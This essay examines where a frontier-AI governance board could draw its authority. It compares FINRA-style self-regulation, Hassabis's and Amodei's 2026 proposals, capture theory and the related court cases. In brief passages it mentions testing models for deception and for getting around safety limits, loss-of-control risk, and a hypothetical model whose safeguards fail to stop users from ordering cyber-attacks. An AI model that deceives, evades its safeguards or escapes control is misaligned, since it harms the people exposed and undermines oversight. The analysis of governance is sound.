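# Who could legitimately create a governance board for frontier AI when governments are weak or captured

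## What the board would do and where its authority could come from

A governance board for frontier AI is a body that sets rules for several competing AI developers and checks that they follow them. Frontier developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general models of their time, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The board differs from a company's own safety committee, which answers to that company. A government does not have to found it.

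The idea gained ground quickly in the summer of 2026, when the heads of three labs each published a plan for outside control of frontier models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plans. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the one that regulates aviation, with power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government, like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI favours an international forum under American leadership that certifies countries and companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. All three accept outside testing, but they disagree about which body should be in charge, and so about where its authority would come from.

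### Six powers, from light to heavy

The authority a founder needs depends on what the board will do. The lightest task is to share safety research and incident reports. Companies can agree on that among themselves, but some help from government is useful because competitors who coordinate may run into antitrust law. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) asks Congress for an exemption and suggests that the president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would shield the companies.

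Anyone may publish a safety standard, but making it binding is harder. Thomas explains that under the private nondelegation doctrine in American law, a private body's rules cannot take legal effect until a government agency approves them. Even without that approval, federal departments could decline to buy from companies that ignore the standards.

Testers need access to a model, ideally before its release. Companies currently grant this access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models up to thirty days before release, and the review would later become a condition of deployment in the United States. This change matters because testers have a reason to be lenient if a company can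 deny them access to its next model. The most sensitive cyber and biological tests also require security clearances, which only a government can grant.

The consent of member companies gives a board only limited authority to certify auditors. The board would decide whose reports on a model count, and the auditors it rejects would never have agreed to its rules. Certification would also have little effect until a regulator, an insurer or a large customer required it.

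Blocking a release means overruling a company when most of its money is at stake. The US government showed in 2026 that it could do this without a board. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable 5 and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. In Thomas's design, the private board would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, and a government supervisor would keep the power to suspend a model already in use. Companies could agree by contract to obey a private board's veto, but a company that can resign from the contract will obey only while resigning would hurt it more than delaying the release.

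The strongest power a board could have is to halt a line of research. Threatening to close a market is less effective at this stage because there is nothing yet to sell, and outsiders may not know the research is happening. Thomas proposes that examiners audit training as well as release, and test models that developers keep for internal use, but this still falls short of ordering a developer to stop. Such an order would need either legal power over what a company does on its own premises or control of the money and computing power that the research uses.

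This ranking is rough. For example, a certificate that nobody relies on constrains a company less than a test whose results reach a prosecutor. But each step generally takes more control away from the company and gives it more reason to question the board's authority.

### Power, authority and legitimacy

Power is the ability to make someone comply, while authority is a right to issue rules that others have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a speed limit. When a state with authority sets a limit of 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to keep to it, even on an empty road with no police around. A farmer who parks a tractor across the same road also makes drivers slow down, but doesn't give them a duty to do so. Legitimacy is what justifies the state's claim to authority, for example because voters chose the legislature that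 set the limit, or because the limit saves lives.

Legitimacy can also mean that people widely believe an institution has the right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes this belief from actually having the right. Good publicity could persuade people that a board has a right it lacks, and a board that does have the right could still fail because nobody believed it did.

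On Buchanan and Keohane's account, authority gives people a reason to comply with a rule whether or not they approve of it. A club member who agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow even one that seems pointless. Similarly, a lab that holds a model back because its engineers find the board's test results convincing is taking advice, while a lab that waits even though its engineers think the test is flawed is accepting the board's authority.

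Authority can also be limited in scope. A manager may have the authority to assign an employee's work but not to require anything dangerous or immoral. A board could likewise have the right to delay a release but not to set prices or choose research topics.

### Where authority could come from

Statute is the strongest source of authority for a board. The economist Stigler (1971) wrote in *The theory of economic regulation* that the state has one resource even its mightiest citizens lack, the power to coerce. Congress could require every frontier developer to join a board, pay for it and obey it. A board's mandate is the act that gives it its tasks and powers. The mandate can be a statute, an order, a contract or a treaty.

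An agency can sometimes delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. Fortune (2026) describes the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to do this. That looks too narrow, since Thomas lists similar arrangements for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. In both accounts the authority comes from Congress, so an agency that wanted to empower an AI board would have to find that authority in existing law or ask Congress for it.

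Companies can instead agree to give a body authority over them. Green's *Rethinking Private Authority* distinguishes private bodies given authority by states from "entrepreneurial" ones, which write their own rules and persuade others to adopt them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be entrepreneurial. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies planned it without government oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, also rests on consent, although the government asked for that consent.

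Consent binds only those who give it, and only if they give it freely. The philosopher A. John Simmons accepts silence as consent only where objecting is easy and does not have ruinous consequences. David Hume compared a citizen who stays in the country of his birth to a man whom others have carried aboard a ship and who can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. A start-up that joins a board because no customer will otherwise deal with it is in a somewhat similar position. The comparison does not settle whether the start-up's consent is binding, because people often make binding commitments to escape something terrible, as when soldiers promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives.

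Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, observes that private associations either depend on voluntary compliance or govern "in the shadow of the state", whose laws and enforcement they need when a member refuses to comply. Without a public authority as a backstop, a board that depends on consent can do the lighter jobs well but will probably struggle to enforce a veto.

Whoever controls money or a market can penalise companies that refuse their conditions. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, together with members of the European Union, to admit AI companies to their combined markets only after testing and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). These conditions can carry authority within each country because its government has a recognised right to decide what companies may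 sell there. An investor or cloud provider that makes the same demand has only its contractual rights and its bargaining power.

A treaty gets its authority from the consent of states, each of which must then make laws for the companies in its jurisdiction. Some lawyers and philosophers think that consent is enough to make a treaty legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane disagree, because many consenting states are undemocratic and systematically violate their own citizens' rights. It is hard to see how such a government could pass on a right to rule that it doesn't have.

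The remaining possible source of authority is proven expertise. Green's chapter *A Theory of Private Authority* treats expertise as a key source of legitimacy, and therefore of consent, because experts can offer benefits to those who follow their rules. But expertise alone does not oblige anyone to obey. A patient with good reason to believe a doctor's diagnosis is still not obliged to have the operation. Pinto (2013), reviewing the book *Who Governs the Globe?*, objects that the sources of authority it lists, including expertise, might better count as sources of influence, with much less reach than the authority of states. Influence may be enough for a board that publishes test results, but Pinto's objection seems right for one that wants to stop a release.

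### Legitimacy by origin and by results

Scharpf, a political scientist, identifies two kinds of reason to obey a collective decision that goes against one's own preferences. The first, which he calls "input", is that the decision came from the people it binds, through a process that expressed what they wanted. The second, "output", is that the decision serves their common interest and solves a problem they could not solve alone or by voluntary cooperation. Output also includes stopping officials from using their powers to benefit themselves and their clients.

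A rule's legitimacy by origin can conflict with its effectiveness. A rule that everyone accepted has a strong claim to legitimacy, but seeking unanimity may prevent any effective rule from being adopted. A board on which each lab held a veto would have this problem. Majority decisions can solve more problems, but they require some other assurance that the majority will not exploit the minority.

Scharpf was writing about elected governments, and his scheme does not fit an AI board well, because most of the people who bear the risk are outside the companies that the rules bind. Even if every lab agreed to the rules, a hospital whose computers a model might attack would not have consented to them. National borders add to the problem. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put people out of work in France who had no vote over them. An American board's decisions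 would likewise affect users in Seoul or Brussels who had no vote over them, and Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

Good results might eventually make up for a weak origin, but a new board has no results to show, and its later successes will mostly be attacks that never happened. Nguyen and colleagues add that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, so early verdicts deserve only provisional confidence. A new board therefore has to rely on its origin or on how it conducts itself. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt calls the second source "throughput", meaning the efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation of what happens between input and output. A board could offer that from its first week by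 publishing its reasons and hearing appeals.

### Capture, weakness and slowness

People who want to go around a government often call it captured. The idea goes back to Stigler, who held that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He cited, among other examples, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but readers have attached it to his argument ever since.

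Under the stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), regulation is captured when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it from the public interest towards the industry's interests. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and plausibly caused a good part of it. Showing that the industry benefited is not enough, since a sound rule may also suit the companies, and neither is showing a motive. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president to leave the Interstate Commerce Commission alone because it would come to see things the railroads' way, and scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss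 reply that the letter records one interested observer's prediction rather than what the commission did.

Stigler worried about rules that keep newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Axios reports critics' fear that AI safety rules will entrench the biggest labs, which already have the lawyers and security teams that certification demands. A government that dropped its plans under lobbying would instead raise suspicion of corrosive capture. Neither the fear nor the suspicion proves capture. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one practical yardstick for the public interest is the purpose Congress wrote into a statute. That yardstick works badly where Congress has not yet legislated, as with a federal regulator for frontier AI, so capture is harder to establish there than people who use the word confidently imply.

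Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. So evidence of some industry influence is not enough to show that a regulator should be bypassed.

A regulator can also be weak, with too little staff, money or legal authority to do the job, whatever its intentions. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year and notes that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, has much of the necessary expertise but would need a statute to become a full supervisor. Such bodies are also fragile. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, notes that the United States dismantled and repurposed its AI Safety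 Institute in less than two years.

A government with ample staff and legal powers may still act only after the technology has moved on. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, observe that companies release new capabilities faster than policymakers can react. Delay can also lead to capture. Wallsten cites Steven Callander, who describes a race between policymakers trying to learn enough to act and a new industry gathering the political power to shape the rules in its own favour.

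The right remedy depends on whether a regulator is weak, slow or captured. A weak regulator needs money or a better statute. A slow one needs powers it can use before all the facts are known. If a thoroughly captured regulator is given either remedy, the industry gets the benefit.

### Five questions and a test situation

Readers can apply this discussion to a particular board by asking five questions. The questions suit both an industry club and a treaty body, so the answers can be compared.

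1. Who authorised the board? The answer might be a legislature, an agency, a group of states or the companies themselves, and it fixes the board's legitimacy by origin.
2. Whom does it bind? A board of volunteers may miss the developers with most reason to stay away.
3. What happens to a company that refuses? It may face bad publicity, a lost contract, a fine or a court order. It may also face nothing.
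4. Who can remove or overrule the board? Thomas would let a company appeal first to the board, then to a government supervisor and finally to a federal court, while only the board could dismiss its own members.
5. Who pays for it? Nguyen and colleagues compare labs that fund their own evaluators with the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate them, an arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas would put a levy on the providers of computing power instead, so that no single developer could threaten to withdraw its money.

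Suppose a company wants to release a new model next week. Pre-deployment testing shows that the model can carry out a serious cyber-attack and that its safeguards do not reliably stop a user from ordering one. The company thinks the test exaggerates the danger, and a competitor is close behind. This situation is plausible, since fears about cyber-attacks lay behind both of Washington's interventions in the summer of 2026. The board has a week to make the company wait, if it has the right to do so and a way to enforce its decision.

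## FINRA and the proposal to copy it: a private board with powers from Congress

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation, but it can fine a stockbroker or put a brokerage out of business. Demis Hassabis wants a similar body for frontier AI, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has helped draft a plan for one. Whether such a body would work depends on where FINRA's powers come from and whether Congress could grant similar powers to an AI board.

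### Where FINRA's powers come from

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let American stock exchanges govern themselves but gave the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) powers to step in if needed. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this arrangement to brokers who traded outside the exchanges. They could form an association and register it with the SEC, and the association would discipline its members. To register, it had to show the SEC that it could enforce the law against its members and would give them a fair hearing. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to become FINRA.

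William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said that the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. Congress expanded the SEC's role in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, according to an August 2026 analysis from the Cato Institute. It brought more of the private bodies' rules and penalties under SEC review and gave the SEC more power to rewrite those rules and enforce the law directly.

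Membership was optional at first. Since 1983 federal law has required nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. A brokerage still signs a membership agreement, but its consent means little because it can't do business without signing, and its duty to obey comes from the statute.

FINRA drafts its own rules and files them with the SEC, which invites public comment and decides whether to approve them. Disciplinary cases begin inside FINRA, where a panel of three hearing officers manages the hearing, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication*. The court's opinion in *Frank Black v. SEC* (2026) describes the appeals process. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, and the appeal usually suspends the penalty.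 FINRA must notify the SEC of any final sanction, and the firm can ask the SEC to review it, then go to a federal court of appeals.

FINRA had roughly 3,200 member firms and around 4,000 staff in 2024. It spends more than $1 billion a year, and most of that money comes from the industry. Thomas notes that its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor may not have a material business relationship with any member firm.

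### Whether FINRA protects investors

Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that pay for it over the small investors it should protect. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, also reports whistleblowers' complaints that FINRA does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks the fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply.

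One test of this criticism is FINRA's power to label a high-risk brokerage "restricted", which warns investors away. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified. It based the count on public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and ties to brokers from expelled firms. SLCG advises law firms that work on securities disputes, so it isn't neutral, and one year is a short trial.

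*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, examined records for the whole profession from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA can bar people from the industry, so these figures suggest that it lets many repeat offenders stay. The study had no comparable group under direct government regulation, so it doesn't show whether a government agency would do better.

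There is some reason to doubt that one would. A bill in the House of Representatives would move FINRA's rulemaking, inspections and enforcement to the SEC. In The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, the consultant Jon Glass points out that FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year, funded largely by industry fees. The SEC lost hundreds of employees in 2025, and its enforcement actions against investment advisers and their representatives fell from 130 to roughly 90 in a year. Larry Shumbres, who runs a financial technology company, says the advisers and brokers he hears from would all prefer to report to the SEC because it has fewer rules.

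That preference counts against the view that FINRA is captured, since an industry that controlled its regulator would presumably want to keep it. But large brokerages may feel differently from small ones, and the whistleblowers complained about leniency towards the large ones. The evidence fits what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture better than anything stronger. Investors probably lose something to FINRA's leniency but would lose more if nobody carried out its inspections. Steele (2026) similarly argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulation can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight.

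### What Hassabis proposes

Thomas suggested a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google published its own version in June. The idea became prominent on 14 July, when Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of its money, because good engineers and large-scale testing are expensive. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis added that independent members should be the majority and that the body should ideally be running before the end of the year.

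The body would first define frontier models by choosing benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and setting the scores that qualify. Any organisation with a qualifying model would become a "Frontier Lab", whatever its country and whether or not it lets others download the model. Start-ups and universities whose models score lower would be exempt.

Thomas would instead set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations used in training, which only a handful of models exceed. This measures a model's size better than its abilities, but regulators could use it immediately. Thomas would also let the government supervisor change the threshold, because established companies have an interest in setting it to suit themselves. Hassabis leaves that power with the standards body, which seems a mistake if the labs pay for the body and sit on its board.

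Frontier labs would submit their models for testing. The tests would cover cyber and biological capabilities, deception, and attempts to get around safety limits. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security is involved. At first the body would write the tests in consultation with frontier labs and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write tests on its own and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune their models to pass. It would also encourage labs to publish technical details, protect their systems against intruders, vet key staff and fund safety research.

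Hassabis's "up to 30 days" sets a maximum length for the voluntary review before release, not the minimum that Kahn describes. A lab that handed over its model five days before release would therefore still be cooperating. Hassabis also doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become a condition of entering the US market, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepts the practical case for starting with volunteers but wants a precise roadmap to compulsory rules, along with independent audits. According to TechCentral, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), has noted that international standards bodies for banking and money laundering worked because ignoring them carried real penalties. Hassabis's answer is that the "frontier" label would carry prestige, which might persuade a lab to take the first test but gives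 it little reason to accept a bad result.

The body's most ambitious power would be to coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough. The essay gives this half a sentence and doesn't explain who would call for a slowdown or what would happen to a lab that didn't comply. Antitrust law would also be an obstacle, so this part of the plan probably needs Congress even more than the testing does.

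Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Their support suggests that the companies might join, but it is weak evidence that they would obey, because they would be joining at a stage with no penalties.

### The plan to use the SEC

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering its own plan for an AI regulator. The regulator would report to the SEC, according to Eastland and Cook in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about cyber-attacks and AI companies frustrated by the government's improvised restrictions, and both industries would help set the standards. In September, the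 Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) said the administration was still considering such a body. A planned executive order on frontier AI has stalled.

The SEC almost certainly can't set up a compulsory version under existing law, because the Maloney Act covers associations of brokers and dealers, not of AI developers. The SEC could advise a voluntary board, but it couldn't use that act to make developers join or to give the board's rules legal force. Thomas also considers legislation essential.

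The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates risk management, already provides some of the other pieces of a FINRA-style board. Every major American lab except Musk's xAI belongs to it. According to Lawfare, the forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. The executive branch could provide some oversight by itself, but only Congress can grant statutory authority and make membership compulsory.

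Even with a new statute, the SEC would be an odd choice of supervisor. Thomas points out that no agency has more experience supervising self-regulatory organisations, but the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge a cyber or biological test. Thomas would instead make part of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, the supervisor.

The SEC's traditional independence from the president is no longer a strong argument for it either. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* explains that the ruling covers similar commissions that exercise executive power, except possibly the Federal Reserve. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for independence, so in the proposal the supervisor could not dismiss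 the board's members.

### How much power Congress can give a private body

The US Constitution limits this solution. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* describes two arguments that FINRA's opponents have made in court. If FINRA is private, they argue, Congress has given it too much government power with too little supervision. If it is part of the government, they argue, its hearing officers hold their posts unlawfully because nobody appointed them as the Constitution requires.

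Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has pressed this argument furthest. FINRA accused Alpine of misappropriating more than $54.5 million, and in March 2022 it fined the firm $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion. Alpine sued. While the case was under way, FINRA began a faster proceeding that could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the merits.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) explains the court's concern that immediate expulsion would shut Alpine out of the whole securities industry, and that a later victory might come too late to save the business. The ruling was preliminary and narrow. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Clips One of FINRA's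 Wings* points out that the court left open whether FINRA has too much executive power in general.

FINRA has done well in court since then. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case in June 2025 (Carlton Fields, *U.S. Supreme Court Denies Alpine's Petition Challenging Constitutionality of FINRA Enforcement Proceedings*). In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight claims and held that FINRA is a private body under sufficient SEC oversight (AltsWire, *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*). The eighth claim, that firms facing penalties have a right to a jury, must start in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine plans to appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*).

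Another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*, has since reached the D.C. Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free markets, filed a brief in July 2026 (Andrews and Morgan, *Brief of Washington Legal Foundation as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner and Vacatur*), when the court had not yet scheduled a hearing. The foundation relies on the Appointments Clause, which has the president appoint senior officials with the Senate's approval and allows Congress to let the president, a court or a department head appoint lower-ranking ones.

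Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, applies the argument to AI. FINRA's people write regulations and enforce federal law although none of them went through this process, so Morgan considers FINRA unconstitutional and thinks a copy would be too. Howell's finding that FINRA is private counts against this view. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* replies that the label "private" shouldn't matter, because otherwise the government could escape constitutional limits by handing its powers to a corporation.

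The courts disagree more sharply about horse racing. In 2020 Congress created the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit that makes and enforces national rules for thoroughbred racing under the FTC. FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* follows the litigation. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then gave the FTC power to change them, modeled on the SEC's power over FINRA, and three appeals courts upheld the Authority's rulemaking power under the amended law.

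The dispute is now about enforcement. In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit held that the FTC could control the Authority's investigators well enough by changing its rules. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026, reasoning that by the time the FTC reviews a penalty, the Authority has already searched premises, issued subpoenas and imposed fines. The court said FINRA is different because the SEC can enforce the rules itself, cancel FINRA's registration and remove its directors.

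The Fifth Circuit has suspended the effect of its ruling, and the Authority still operates in most racing states. Oklahoma and other challengers have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Sixth Circuit's decision (Drummond, West and colleagues, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). The Authority said it would ask the Court to overturn the Fifth Circuit's. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* describes Supreme Court review as likely because the appeals courts now openly conflict.

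These cases leave room for an AI board but make it harder to design. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce rules directly, which meets one of the Fifth Circuit's concerns. But if only the board can remove its own members, the supervisor loses another power that the court said set FINRA apart. That removal rule would protect the board from the White House but also make the board easier to challenge in court.

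Cato argues more generally that a private board may be unconstitutional if it has too little supervision, but that too much will cause the delays the board was supposed to avoid. Cato would leave research, testing and audits to private bodies. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a company or block a release, or would review it promptly and independently before it took effect.

That division seems sensible. Cato's further suggestion, to create a separate private body for each kind of risk, is less convincing. One for cyber-attacks would answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biology would answer to the health department. Few people can test frontier models well, and this would spread them over several organisations. Cato itself warns that companies might look for the most lenient body.

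### A handful of firms and no experienced supervisor

FINRA's structure works partly because it has so many members. No single brokerage can dominate the elections for industry seats or cripple FINRA by withholding its fees, and expelling one firm barely affects the market. If five AI labs shared ten industry seats equally, each would have two. Expelling a lab would disrupt many customers and give its business to its rivals on the board.

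To address some of this, Thomas would have the labs elect industry governors jointly and have independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Thomas also expects rivalry to keep enforcement honest, because any given rule burdens some labs more than others and somebody will always gain from enforcing it. That may be true of a single rule, but in such a small group every lab knows it will be examined too, which gives it a reason to go easy on the others. The labs may also share an interest in rules that keep newcomers out.

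The harms also differ. A dishonest broker usually hurts particular customers, who can complain and sometimes get their money back. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Sanctions Upheld Against Consultant Seeking Jury Trial* (2026) describes a case that reached the Sixth Circuit, in which FINRA had ordered a consultant to pay $130,000 in restitution and banned him from the industry. Restitution would do little after an attack on a power grid, so an AI board would have to act before the harm, based on tests that are still immature.

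It would also have trouble reaching everyone. TechCentral points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, the numbers that let others run it. Several leading Chinese labs publish theirs. Thomas would make American cloud providers and business users responsible for using only models that had passed, and accepts that this would work better for companies than for individuals. Foreign developers would have no vote on the rules. Thomas compares them to foreign companies that list their shares in New York under rules they didn't write. Kahn notes that a condition on market access wouldn't cover a model that a government built for its own military.

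The lack of an experienced supervisor is probably a bigger problem than the small membership. The safeguards against dominant members depend on a supervisor outside the board who can veto a governor, approve the budget, or write a rule when the board won't. The SEC had four decades of experience with self-regulation before Congress strengthened its powers in 1975. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Kahn reports that the administration had already replaced its original choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic.

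### Amodei's alternative: a federal agency

If the government has to make the hardest decisions anyway, it could run the whole system. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo tests for four risks: cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable danger.

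Its authority would be limited to those four risks, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, the evaluator can't block a release.

Amodei's plan has more room for private bodies than the comparison with the FAA suggests. The testing could be done by a government agency or by private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei and Hassabis therefore disagree mostly about who makes the final decision and when the rules become compulsory.

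| | FINRA | Hassabis's standards body | Amodei's agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it? | Congress, through the SEC | The labs' consent at first, with federal oversight; a compulsory stage would need Congress | Congress |
| Whom does it bind? | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public | Volunteers, then anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Developers of models above a computing threshold |
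| What happens to a company that refuses? | A fine or expulsion | No formal penalty at first, then exclusion from the US market | The government blocks or reverses the release |
| Who can overrule it? | The SEC, then federal courts | Left open | Left open |
| Who pays? | Mainly the industry | Mainly the industry | Left open |

An agency has the clearer mandate, and it avoids most of the trouble over private power. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private administrator helped the FCC run a subsidy fund, because the administrator only advised and the FCC stayed in control. Private testers who report to an AI agency would be in a similar position. But after *Slaughter*, the president could probably fire the agency's leaders at will. A president could then press them to clear a favoured company's model or hold back a critic's. The agency would also have to recruit engineers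 on government pay, unless Congress made an exception.

Suppose the company with the dangerous cyber model still wants to release it next week. In the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan, the company could release it over the standards body's objection. In the compulsory stage, the model would have failed its test and the company would have to wait. It could then argue, as Alpine did, that a private body was destroying its business before any public official had reviewed the decision. Its argument would be weaker than Alpine's, since Alpine faced expulsion and this company would face only a delay, but a competitor close behind would make even a short delay expensive. Cato suggests that Congress set fixed deadlines for agency review and decide in advance whether a company may release a model with temporary safeguards while it appeals. Under Amodei's plan, a public official would sign the original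 order, and the company would have to persuade a court that the official was wrong.

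## The White House Accord: a government that leaves the companies to police themselves

A compulsory FINRA for AI would need an act of Congress. In 2026 the Trump administration relied on measures that the president could take alone. All of them were voluntary except that summer's improvised restrictions on two models. The best known is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge on safety controls that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted and six companies signed in September.

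### The order Trump cancelled and the order he signed

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, called the heads of Wall Street's banks to an urgent meeting about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which could find and exploit security flaws in software on its own. The White House then drafted an executive order on testing such models before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony a few hours before. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump calls off AI executive order* (2026), he told reporters that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

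The draft let companies choose whether to give the government access to a model for 90 days before its launch, and a clause ruled out any compulsory licence, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) would have run classified tests. The only mandatory provision required the attorney general to enforce computer-crime law against people who use AI to break into computers.

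Accounts differ on who changed Trump's mind. Politico reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, phoned him that morning to object because he worried that a voluntary review could one day become mandatory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg called too, but Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta each said the conversation with Trump took place only after he had decided. The industry was also divided about the draft. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that OpenAI's lobbyist Chris Lehane broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

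Trump signed a similar order on 2 June. Under the main change, described in Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers may now submit a model for review 30 days before release. The NSA administers classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and the order again disclaims any power to require a licence. Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies could still release powerful models under it (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

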